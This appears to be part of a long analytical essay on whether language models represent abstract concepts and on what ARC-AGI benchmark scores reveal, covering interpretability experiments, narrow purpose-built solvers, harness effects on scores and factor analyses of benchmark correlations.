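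The researchers then gave the model letter-string puzzles that needed only "next". Its accuracy was 35% with the ordinary alphabet, 10% with two letters moved, and 0% with ten or twenty moved. These results are weak evidence because each alphabet had only 20 prompts and the model did badly even with the ordinary alphabet. The vectors for these puzzles also formed a separate group from those for the list and star questions, with no sign of a shared representation of "next".

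Failing to find a concept vector doesn't prove that the model lacks the concept. This kind of RSA can only find a concept that appears as a similar direction in the vectors, and a model might encode "next" in a more complicated way. The questions also differed more from one another than the antonym questions did, since one kind relied on memory and the others on reading a row of symbols. The 2026 study left out "previous" and "next", so the result comes from only two sizes of Llama 3.1.

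### Evidence for symbols

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result. The team included Taylor Webb, who led the original work on analogy in GPT-3. They gave Llama 3 70B sequences such as "lamp river lamp, cup stone cup, door cloud", which follow an ABA pattern, so the next word should be "door". Other prompts followed an ABB pattern, in which the last word repeats the second. The words were random, so knowing which words usually go together didn't help. The model got 95% right.

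The researchers found three groups of heads that work in sequence:

- Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, compare the words within each example. At the second "lamp", they register that it repeats the first word, and so mark it as an A.
- Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, look at the marks on the completed examples and predict that the next item is an A.
- Retrieval heads, in the later layers, find the word that plays the role of A in the unfinished example and output "door".

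To test this, the team compared prompts containing "lamp river lamp" with prompts containing "river lamp lamp". Both end in "lamp", which is an A in the first and a B in the second. When they pasted head outputs from one prompt into the other, the answer shifted towards the rule of the prompt the outputs came from. Since the word was the same, the heads must have carried its role. The team also switched off the highest-scoring heads of each type, a few at a time, and the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they switched off low-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to remove nearly all of them to get the same result.

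This is stronger evidence than similarity alone, because it shows that the model uses the abstract roles. But the roles weren't completely abstract, since the outputs of the early and middle heads still contained some information about the particular words. The researchers think this might explain why models sometimes reason better about some subjects than others.

Yang and colleagues changed the words in the prompt and kept its layout, while Opiełka and colleagues changed the layout. Their results seem to conflict, especially since the symbolic induction heads are nearly the same heads that make up function vectors (their scores had a correlation of 0.82). The results are compatible if these heads ignore which words fill a pattern but depend on how the prompt presents it. A model with such heads would cope with new vocabulary better than with a new kind of question.

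### When do such mechanisms develop?

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks on the ABA and ABB patterns to find out what makes them learn roles. In some training sets, half of the tokens appeared only as A and the other half only as B, so a network could succeed by memorising which tokens belong to which group. At test time, Li and Webb swapped the groups but kept the rules the same.

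With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, networks trained this way did nearly perfectly on ordinary test problems but failed when the groups were swapped. Networks trained on the same vocabulary without fixed groups passed the swapped test. So did networks with larger vocabularies, whether or not their training tokens had fixed groups. No one could have predicted from ordinary test scores which networks would fail.

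Li and Webb also tested whether a network used abstract roles. They changed its internal representation of the role and counted how often its answer switched to the one the other rule would give. With 100 tokens, the answer switched 5% of the time with two rules and 95% of the time with ten. More training examples and a larger vocabulary had similar effects. The design of the network mattered much less, since even a simple network without attention heads learned to use roles when its training data were varied enough.

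This is the most direct evidence that how a network solves a problem affects its performance under distribution shift. But these networks learned one artificial task, and they developed only the first of Llama's three groups of heads. Some networks with few tokens also did well on ordinary new problems before they showed much sign of using roles, though roles did appear with much longer training.

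### Objects and relations in newer models

Studies from 2026 extended this work to newer models and to pictures. *Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta et al., 2026) adapts a task that psychologists use with children. The model sees two pictures with the same made-up name, which might both show a small shape, a large one and a small one. It must choose which of two more pictures has that name. One has the same size pattern with new shapes, while the other has the original shapes in a different pattern.

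GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the matching pattern every time. GPT-5.4-mini chose it only 32% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 43% when they had to answer immediately, so both tended to choose the familiar shapes. When asked to think step by step, GPT-5.4-mini rose to 83% and Claude Haiku 4.5 to nearly 100%. The top models scored perfectly partly because the test was easy, and GPT-5.4 fell to 82.5% when the pictures had only the number of objects in common.

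The researchers could look inside only the open models, the largest of which had 38 billion parameters. In those that preferred the pattern, the early layers gave similar representations to pictures with the same shapes, and the later layers to pictures with the same pattern. In the smallest Qwen3.5 model, which chose at random, the representations mainly reflected shapes in every layer.

In Gemma-4-26B, switching off three attention heads cut the accuracy of the model's direct answers from 100% to 50%, which is chance. Switching off the same heads also hurt performance on ARC-AGI-1 more than switching off three random heads did. That suggests they do something general, though not necessarily abstraction. The researchers found the heads by comparing trials in which the right answer was "A" with trials in which it was "B", and the strongest head is very near the end of the network, so it might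 only pass on a choice that earlier layers have made.

### Which theory of concepts fits?

Psychologists' theories of human concepts make different predictions about what a model should represent internally. Gentner's structure-mapping theory gives relations a larger role than attributes, and Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, found signs of this in models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They tested analogies such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to George Orwell", using only those for which the model knew both facts. Information about the individual people and books was present inside the model whether or not it answered correctly, but information about the relation ("author of") was missing much more often when it answered wrongly.

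The models also had trouble using a relation once they had found it. Replacing the first pair with one that had worked in another analogy corrected up to 38% of a model's errors. For the rest, the researchers copied the representation of the first pair's second member ("Jane Austen") to the word "as", which corrected up to another 38%. They reported the best result from many combinations of layers, so the true benefit is probably smaller. They contrast the models with people, who usually find it harder to identify the relation than to use it.

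*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also found support for structure-mapping in tiny networks that learned two sets of objects with matching relations. The networks learned similar vectors for objects with the same role, and could then get from any object to its counterpart by adding one fixed vector. The researchers saw similar signs in larger language models. Making the tiny networks larger didn't reliably improve their performance on analogies, although it did help them combine known facts.

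Similarity theories fit other results better. A function vector works best on prompts that resemble those it came from, as exemplar theory predicts, and the early layers of the picture models rely on shared objects. Even concept vectors don't rule these theories out, because later layers may compare cases by resemblance after earlier layers have picked out the relevant features. The evidence shows which features models represent, but is less informative about whether they compare cases by similarity or by an explicit mapping.

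The Spanish antonyms are closer to what Hofstadter had in mind. The concept vector supplied "opposite" and the prompt determined its form. But the vector only altered a choice between tasks already in the prompt. Copycat could replace "successor" with "predecessor" because the problem required it. None of these experiments tested whether a model's concepts can change in that way.

### From open models to frontier models

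The largest models in the concept-vector studies date from 2024, and none of the work described here looked inside a leading closed model. The results of Li and Webb suggest that larger models trained on more varied data might have more general concepts, but nobody can infer that from networks that learned only ABA and ABB. In the steering experiments, the researchers multiplied the vectors by 10 or 15 before adding them, so the results show how a model can be made to behave but not how it behaves without intervention.

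The changes were also mild. A new language or question type leaves the task clear, whereas a user's request may contain errors or a hidden instruction. No study here measured concept vectors across many models and checked whether models with more consistent vectors lost less performance under a shift, so it is unknown whether a high Concept-RSA score predicts a smaller loss.

Such a forecast is even harder for reasoning models. With its three heads switched off, Gemma-4-26B chose at random when it had to answer directly. But when Minegishi and colleagues let it think step by step with the heads still off, it got all 60 trials right, although anyone who had inspected only those heads would have expected it to fail.

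## Can a high score be obtained without general ability?

A system's ARC score can rise while the system gets no better at anything else. A developer can build a system for this one test, tune an existing model to the test's format, or change the software that runs the model. Most people who rely on ARC scores never examine the systems behind them, and they tend to take a higher score as a sign of broader ability.

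The best general-purpose models are now close to the maximum on all three versions of the test. This selection, in per cent, is from ARC Prize's *Results*, with scores up to November 2026:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100.00 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5 | 94.2 | 99.09 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5 | 83.9 | 72.44 |
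| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5 | 81.7 | 2.55 |
| Grok 4.7 | 90.2 | 61.4 | 10.05 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 87.5 | 42.4 | not listed |

At least ten models score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so it no longer distinguishes the top models. A score on one version of ARC can also predict poorly how a model will do on another. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small score the same on ARC-AGI-1 and about two points apart on ARC-AGI-2, but 70 points apart on ARC-AGI-3. Some of that 70-point gap may come from the software used to run the models.

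### A network that has only seen grids

A small neural network that cost 67 cents to train and run scored 44% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1. It is a transformer, the design behind most language models, but it has never processed any text. The blogger mvakde, who built it, reports in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that training took an hour and a half on a single graphics card.

The network starts with random parameters and learns from the demonstrations of all the puzzles at once, including the test puzzles, whose answers stay hidden. Recoloured, rotated and mirrored copies of the grids add variety to the training data. Each puzzle has its own vector, which training adjusts until the network can reproduce that puzzle's demonstrations, so the vector comes to represent the puzzle's rule. To answer a puzzle, the network combines the test grid with the puzzle's vector and produces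 an output grid.

mvakde then took parts of the system away. Without the vectors, the score fell to 24%. It fell to the same level when the network recorded a cell's position in one dimension instead of three, and to 20% when it trained on each puzzle separately. The network evidently gains a lot from what the puzzles have in common, and mvakde notes that every concept in the evaluation set also appears in the training set.

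The trained network has no use outside ARC. It can't read a question or label a photograph, and it needs more training even for a new grid puzzle, because it has to learn a vector for each one. A network with the same design could learn to process text, but it wouldn't need to train on ARC first.

Other narrow systems score higher. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem*, Hu (2026) treats the grids as pictures and trains a network only on ARC data, which scores 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1. LeGris and colleagues tested online workers, who averaged 64.2% on the public evaluation tasks, so a system with no other abilities can come close to an average person's score.

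These systems do much worse on ARC-AGI-2. mvakde's network scores 7% there, a relative drop of 84%. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM, a small purpose-built model, fell from 32% to 2%, or 94%. A drop this large doesn't show that a system is narrow, since Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a vision-language model with much wider uses, fell from 22.7% to 1.9%, or 92%. ARC-AGI-2 is harder for every kind of system, and those with low scores on ARC-AGI-1 have very low scores on ARC-AGI-2.

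mvakde suspects that language models' ARC scores are narrow too. On this view, the gains come from post-training (the training that follows a model's initial training on text), probably with large numbers of artificial ARC puzzles, because models without it remain in single digits on ARC-AGI-2. That evidence fits another explanation equally well. Post-training also teaches models to reason at length, which helps with many tasks besides grids. Only the developers know how many grid puzzles they used.

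### A program that searches for rules

AlexNot contains no neural network. It looks for the short computer program that best compresses a puzzle's demonstrations, as Case and Danger explain in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*.

Suppose that the row 1 0 0 0 becomes 1 1 1 1 in one demonstration, and 0 0 2 0 0 becomes 0 0 2 2 2 in another. Each candidate rule has a cost, made up of the length of its program and the length of the corrections it needs. With invented costs in bits, and 8 bits to specify any one cell, the comparison might be:

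| Candidate | Program | Corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the whole row | 20 | 16 | 36 |
| Draw a line rightwards to the edge | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| List the five new cells | 40 | 0 | 40 |

Filling the row is the simplest rule, but it gets two cells wrong in the second demonstration. The list gets every cell right, but it is long and would not help with a new grid. The line has the lowest total, so AlexNot would select it.

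There are too many possible programs to check them all, so AlexNot uses an evolutionary search, which alters promising programs and keeps the better variants. Hand-written pattern-matchers, based on core knowledge, guide the search towards likely rules. AlexNot ends with a range of possible answers, each with an estimated probability, and a person can read every step.

AlexNot scores 13.33% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2, equivalent to 16 of the 120 puzzles. Each puzzle takes 30 seconds of processor time and costs a small fraction of a cent. When Case and Danger combined it with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 contest, the combined system scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.

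The system is extremely specialised, but its method of compression and search works on at least two very different kinds of problem. Case and Danger built a second version, AlexNot-ODE, that looks for differential equations, which describe how fast something changes given its present state. From a few noisy measurements, it rediscovered known equations in physics, the life sciences and business.

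Still, two people made that transfer by deciding that the method suited equations and writing a new version of the program. The grid-solving program would not have found an equation if given a table of measurements. A deployed system usually has to handle unfamiliar conditions without being rewritten first, and AlexNot's ARC score is no reason to expect that AlexNot would.

### The 2026 contest entries

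The ARC Prize Foundation's yearly contest rewards systems that do well on hidden puzzles with limited hardware. In the ARC-AGI-2 track, each system runs offline on four graphics processors for at most twelve hours and may give two answers per test grid, according to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026). ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes contest entries as "purpose-built, efficient methods specifically designed for the ARC Prize".

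The best score in 2025 was 24% (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). The target for 2026 was 85% on the private puzzles, and ARC Prize promised the grand prize to the top score because this was the track's last year (*ARC-AGI-2 Competition*). Faisal (*ARC Prize 2026*, 2026) reports that four teams passed the target. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25% (Faisal, 2026; EconoTimes, *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*, 2026). With 120 private puzzles, a score this high could easily be two or three points higher or lower on another set of equal difficulty.

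Chen's system scored slightly above the general-purpose Claude Opus 5, which has 90.4% on ARC Prize's list. The two scores come from different hidden sets and very different budgets. But a reader could not tell from the percentages alone which system can also do unrelated tasks, such as writing a letter.

However, the contest entries are hard to sort into narrow and general systems. Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter network trained from scratch reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that reached 87.22% on the same leaderboard with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a general-purpose language model with 176 billion parameters.

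In Frieder's system, several agents work on the same puzzle in separate workspaces. Each writes and tests a program for the rule, and then another agent, the refiner, inspects their solutions and revises the proposed grids. For ARC-AGI-3, an agent tries short sequences of moves and records in files the rules it has confirmed, the ideas it has ruled out, and scripts it can reuse. A scientist or programmer might work the same way, and nothing about the method is specific to coloured grids.

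But Frieder also adapted the model extensively for the contest. To fit it onto the hardware, he removed some of its sub-networks and stored others at low precision. Removing sub-networks may weaken a model on other tasks. One submission in each track also used parameters trained further by reinforcement learning. Frieder concludes that no single component explains the result. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B gets 42.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in ARC Prize's tests, but it is a different model, so the difference between 42 and 87 doesn't measure what the contest work added.

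Results on ARC-AGI-3 also suggest that the design of the software around a model matters a great deal. Frieder's system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, running on one graphics card. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes an entry that scored 16.53% with the same type of card and a model from the same Qwen3.8 family. The models may have differed in size, which could explain part of the gap.

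The company Poetiq built a solver around OpenAI's GPT-5.2 that has the model write code for each puzzle, runs the code, and repairs its errors. An observer complained that the solver was specific to ARC and might not be useful elsewhere. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports Poetiq's reply that the solver was specialised but the larger system behind it was for general use. Both parts of the reply may be true, but the second would have to be tested on other tasks because an ARC score can't settle it.

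### Training only the part that reads the puzzle

A low score can also mislead. Gendron and colleagues (2024) gave language models abstract reasoning tests in text form, without training them on the tests first, and concluded that the models were weak at abstract reasoning. Yun, Sun and Pavlick (2025), in *What is an "Abstract Reasoner"?*, repeated the experiment with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

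In ACRE, one of the tests, the task is to work out which objects turn on a light. Suppose a brown cube turns it on, a yellow sphere doesn't, and a brown cube together with a blue cylinder does. The correct answer for the cylinder alone is "unknown", because the cube is enough to explain the light. The table gives the percentage correct on this and three other tests. In pointer-value retrieval, one item in a list indicates which other item determines the answer.

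| Test, in text form | Chance | Gendron and colleagues | Yun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | – | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Pointer-value retrieval | – | 0.0 | 21.8 |
| ACRE | 33.3 | 1.4 | 26.4 |
| RAVEN, multiple choice | 12.5 | 2.6 | 12.9 |

Yun and colleagues agree that these results are poor. They attribute the large difference on pointer-value retrieval to the software that extracts an answer from the model's reply. That software alone may have changed the result by more than twenty points.

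The researchers then trained only the model's embedding layer, which turns each token into a vector before any other processing, and left the later layers unchanged. Llama 2 did almost perfectly on ACRE and RAVEN, about as well as when they tuned the whole model. In their interpretation, the later layers could already do the reasoning, but the puzzles had reached them in a form they couldn't use.

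Scores stayed low only on ARC. Yun and colleagues attribute this to the puzzles' complexity and length, which exceeded 2,000 tokens in three-quarters of cases. The RAVEN result is less impressive than it looks because they knowingly used the original version, whose answer options can reveal the correct answer, to match the earlier study.

In another experiment, Yun and colleagues tuned the embedding layer on RAVEN's simplest layout, with one figure per panel, and then moved on to two more complicated layouts. With only 80 examples of a new layout, the model did about as well as a model trained on the full 8,000. This head start was nearly as large when they shuffled the answers during the first round of training, which left no logic to learn, so the model had mostly become familiar with the words in the puzzles rather than learned an abstract skill. They conclude that this kind of tuning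 doesn't necessarily transfer from one dataset to another.

They also tried ACRE with pictures, training a small vision network to feed the same unchanged Llama 2. Llama had scored 26.4% when it read accurate descriptions of the pictures. With the trained vision network it reached 95.5%, ahead of GPT-4o's 62.6%. ACRE includes a set of test problems that differ systematically from the training problems, which makes it possible to compare ordinary scores with scores under a shift:

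| What the trained input network received | Ordinary problems | Systematic shift | Relative degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pictures | 75.8 | 71.7 | 5.4 |
| Symbols, simple network | 91.0 | 86.8 | 4.6 |
| Cut-out pictures of each object | 95.5 | 86.5 | 9.4 |
| Symbols, more flexible network | 98.3 | 84.6 | 13.9 |

The version with the highest ordinary score lost the most under the shift. The three best versions ranked in exactly the reverse order under the shift, though their scores there were only about two points apart. All the versions used the same language model, so the differences come from how the problem was presented to it.

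Llama 2's near-perfect score after tuning is the better guide to performance on a new format if a company can collect thousands of examples of it, and the original 26% is better if the format arrives without warning. Neither score is the model's "real" ability at abstract reasoning. Leading models no longer need such tuning for ARC grids, but that may be partly because they have already trained on so many of them. GPT-5.2 lost 14 points on ARC-AGI-1 when symbols replaced the usual digits, which suggests that training on the usual format had helped.

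### One model, two harnesses

The third way to change a score is to change the harness without changing the model. ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form that outsiders can't read, and condenses the earlier part of the conversation when it gets too long (compaction).

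| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |

The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At the same high setting, the gap is 45 points. More effort raised scores a lot in the Standard harness but made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. More effort also reduced the cost, because the model finished the games in fewer moves. In the Standard harness, the cost fell from about $48,000 at medium effort to $26,000 at maximum. The Provider Adapter runs all cost less than $20,000.

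OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why memory matters so much on this benchmark. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had an official score of only 7.8%, which puzzled the company. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters.

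OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and compacted old moves instead of dropping them. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI reports only the combined effect of the two changes, so the contribution of each is unknown. It estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on these games.

### Which figure describes the model in use?

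ARC Prize chose a plain harness with no tools or special features. According to OpenAI, it did so because a simple setup makes a model's weaknesses easier to see and comparisons between models fairer. If every company could supply its own software, a difference in scores might reflect the engineers' effort rather than the models.

OpenAI argues for testing its models with the settings it uses in its own products. It trains its models to keep their reasoning throughout a long task, and ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, both work that way. OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but a score from a setup that few customers use is still a poor predictor of how the models will perform for customers.

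Chollet has largely accepted the point. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he says general-purpose settings are fair if they "were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and are open to anyone who connects their own software to the model through its API. He concedes that different settings for different companies could make comparisons uneven, but finds this acceptable if the testers report the settings and the cost. His criterion also distinguishes these settings from a contest entry's software. Keeping a model's reasoning helps with any long task, so the higher score doesn't come from a trick that works only on ARC.

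So the higher figure better describes the model for someone who uses it through ChatGPT or Codex, while the lower one is closer for a company whose own software discards the reasoning. The harness also can't turn a weak model into a strong one. OpenAI's official score in the plain harness rose from 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% with GPT-6 Astra within two months.

The lower figure is also evidence of how a model performs under distribution shift, because OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and a harness that discards it is a shift from that training. Faisal reports standard-harness scores for three recent models. For GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, he also reports provider-adapter scores, which match those on ARC Prize's results list. The list's 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 presumably also comes from an adapter, since it is well above the model's standard-harness score.

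| Model | Provider adapter (%) | Standard harness (%) | Relative degradation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100.0 | 70.3 | 29.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7 | 81.2 | 16.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5 | 49.8 | 48.9 |

Claude and Gemini score almost the same with their adapters, but without them Gemini's score falls by nearly three times as large a percentage as Claude's. Astra has the highest score with an adapter and the second highest in the standard harness. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and the companies' adapters may differ in quality. Even so, nobody could have predicted from the near-perfect adapter scores which model would do best without its memory.

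## Do abstraction scores say anything beyond general capability?

Models that do well on ARC also tend to do well on science exams, coding tests and competition mathematics, none of which resemble ARC's grid puzzles. The reason may be a general capability factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for most differences between models across many benchmarks. If ARC scores reflect only this factor, they will still help predict performance elsewhere, but so would almost any other hard test.

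### Finding a common factor

Researchers usually look for such a factor with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the difference between models as possible. Here are four invented models, with scores in per cent. In the last test, a model predicts where a falling ball will land.

| Model | Science | Mathematics | Grid puzzles | Falling balls |
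|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 29 | 41 | 35 |
| B | 51 | 57 | 33 | 39 |
| C | 43 | 49 | 61 | 67 |
| D | 71 | 65 | 65 | 59 |

The average on every test is 50. PCA uses each score's difference from that average, which for model A are −15, −21, −9 and −15. The squares of all sixteen differences add up to 2,864, the total variation in the table.

PCA then finds the weights that make the models' weighted sums vary the most. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always increase the variation. Here, each test gets a weight of 0.5. Model A's weighted sum is −60 × 0.5, or −30, and the others get −10, 10 and 30. The squares of these four sums add up to 2,000, so the first component accounts for 2,000 / 2,864, or 70%, of the variation. This component is just an overall score, and it represents general capability.

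The next component has to be uncorrelated with the first. Its weights are 0.5 each for science and mathematics and −0.5 each for the two puzzle tests, which gives the models scores of −6, 18, −18 and 6. It captures another 25% of the variation and separates B, which is better at academic subjects, from C, which is better at puzzles.

An ability specific to abstraction would appear as a component of this kind, separating several abstraction tests from other tests. The four tests all correlate positively with each other, from 0.40 to 0.90, so positive correlations can't rule out such an ability.

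### How closely benchmarks agree

The research group Epoch AI compared models' rankings on 17 benchmarks (15 according to its description of the method) and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so rankings were only slightly more similar when two benchmarks covered the same subject.

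*Watson & Holmes* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of detective cases, gives correlations for ARC-AGI. It also covers Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, and Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' replies. The comparison includes only models with scores on all five tests.

| | Humanity's Last Exam | Detective cases | Chatbot Arena | ARC-AGI-2 |
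|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.47 | – |

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 correlate almost as strongly with scores on Humanity's Last Exam as with scores on ARC-AGI-1, even though only the exam requires specialist knowledge. We would expect this if all three tests mostly reflected general capability.

These figures also allow a rough check for anything extra. If Humanity's Last Exam stands in for general capability, the partial correlation between the two ARC versions is the correlation left once the exam score has been accounted for:

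```
partial correlation = (r12 − r13 × r23) / √((1 − r13²) × (1 − r23²))

                    = (0.87 − 0.78 × 0.84) / √((1 − 0.78²) × (1 − 0.84²))

                    = 0.215 / 0.340 = 0.63
```

So the two versions of ARC both measure something that the exam doesn't. It could be abstraction, but it could also be familiarity with coloured grids, since some developers have trained their models on grid puzzles far more than others. Some of the 0.63 may also be general capability that the exam missed, because a single exam measures it imperfectly.

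The Epoch Capabilities Index might be a better proxy for general capability. Epoch AI currently combines 59 benchmarks into a single score, which it reports for 264 models. But ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are among the 59, so researchers would have to recalculate the index without them before testing what ARC adds to it. The overlap matters most for models with few results, because a model needs only four benchmark scores to get an index value.

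### Models from different years

Correlations between benchmarks also depend on which models are in the sample. Suppose two old models score 20 and 24 on one test and 24 and 20 on another, while two new models score 80 and 84 on the first and 84 and 80 on the second. The tests rank the models in opposite orders within each generation, but their scores have a correlation of 0.99 across all four models.

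Epoch AI warns that this inflates some of its figures, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Its data for METR Time Horizons, which measures how long a task an AI agent can complete, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Its data for Fiction.liveBench cover only models released since December 2024, so scores on that benchmark have more chance to diverge from scores on others. A correlation over six years of progress is weak evidence of whether ARC separates models of the same generation, which is what someone choosing among current models needs to know.

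In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) measured how much of the general factor comes from models improving over time. For 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, the first component captured 90% of the variation. Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only how far each model was above or below the line. The first component still captured 77% of the variation that remained. Time explains part of the factor, but models that scored above the trend on one benchmark also tended to score above it on the others.

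### Why the factor studies disagree

The main studies agree that there is a large general factor but not on its size or on what else there is.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variation | Other structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | Knowledge and reading |
| Epoch AI | Those with 8 or more scores | Drawn from an index of 39 | About 50% | "Claudiness" |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | Reasoning; execution |

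Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, took their models from a public website and removed near-duplicates. Every pair of tests was positively correlated, and the average correlation was 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for tests of human ability. Most of the models were only months old, so differences in age are unlikely to be the main cause of these high correlations. But the models varied greatly in size, and larger models tended to score higher on the general factor (a correlation of 0.54).

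Ilić and Gignac had expected to find four groups of abilities, but one of them, fluid reasoning, did not emerge. Their three tests of it were school mathematics problems, elementary mathematics questions and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description. HellaSwag had a correlation of 0.95 with a reading test but only 0.45 with the elementary mathematics questions. None of the study's twelve tests resembled ARC or Raven's matrices, so it can't show whether such tests would have formed a group. The researchers also leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning what models have learned from training.

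Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds a second component in benchmark scores besides general capability, but it is only borderline significant. Models that score high on it tend to be strong at long practical tasks and weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name. The component therefore seems to reflect one company's priorities rather than a basic type of ability. Epoch AI also filled in missing scores using those of similar models, which may have made the models look more alike than they are.

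After removing the general factor, Krakauer found that two pairs of benchmarks were positively correlated: competition mathematics with hard science questions, and school mathematics with short programming problems. Krakauer interprets the mostly negative correlations between the other benchmarks as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor. But the method itself produces much of that pattern. When five tests have nearly equal weights, each model's residuals (the parts of its scores that the general factor doesn't explain) add up to roughly zero, so the correlations between residuals must average about −0.25, close to the −0.24 that Krakauer found.

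Krakauer also reports that the general factor weakened when reasoning models arrived. On four benchmarks, the first component captured 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024 but 64% among those from late 2024 onwards. The later group contains only four models, and Krakauer accepts that this is too few to confirm a change. (The list of benchmarks includes one called ARC, but that is an older science quiz, not Chollet's puzzles.)

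The ADeLe Team, which has a competing method, blames the disagreements on changing populations of models and on sets of benchmarks that are too narrow. PCA can detect an ability only if models differ in it, so an ability that nearly all models have, or nearly all lack, produces no component. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 varied little when it was new, and scores on ARC-AGI-1 now vary little among the top models. The choice of tests also matters, because five similar academic and coding tests will produce a larger first component than a mixture that includes computer use and video games.

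The percentages in the table also come from different calculations, since Ilić and Gignac used factor analysis, a method related to PCA. Comparing the percentages therefore can't show whether the general factor is growing or shrinking.

### What does ARC-AGI group with?

A rough 2026 clustering of 27 benchmarks, based on how similarly models perform on them, puts ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in a group with Humanity's Last Exam, research-level mathematics, several long programming tasks and VPCT, a test of predicting which bucket a ball will fall into. Such a mixed group isn't good evidence of a common skill, and these benchmarks may cluster only because most of them are recent and hard.

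Another 2026 analysis gives more support for abstraction as a separate ability. It estimates four abilities for each test-taker instead of one, and finds that ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT are the clearest measures of one of them, which the analysts call fluid intelligence. But only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs gave different results for the four abilities until the analysts added assumptions about how people and models should rank. The data also included human test-takers. Most people find these puzzles easy and expert science questions nearly impossible, while many models show the opposite pattern. The separate ability may therefore be due in large part to differences between people and models, which don't help in choosing between two models.

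Even if the grouping of ARC with VPCT is real, spatial skill may explain it. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) argues that ARC draws on visuospatial reasoning and leaves out the large part of human abstraction that depends on language and concerns things nobody can see. "Justice" and "prime number" are examples. On that view, a model with a high ARC score might handle an unfamiliar floor plan well but an unfamiliar legal rule badly.

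The paper also points out that many of the best ARC systems turn the puzzles into computer programs. They can then use what they learned from enormous amounts of code, so the puzzles may not isolate spatial skill either.

### What would show that abstraction scores add something

If ARC mostly reflects the general factor, its scores can still roughly indicate overall capability, but they aren't evidence of a special ability to handle new conditions.

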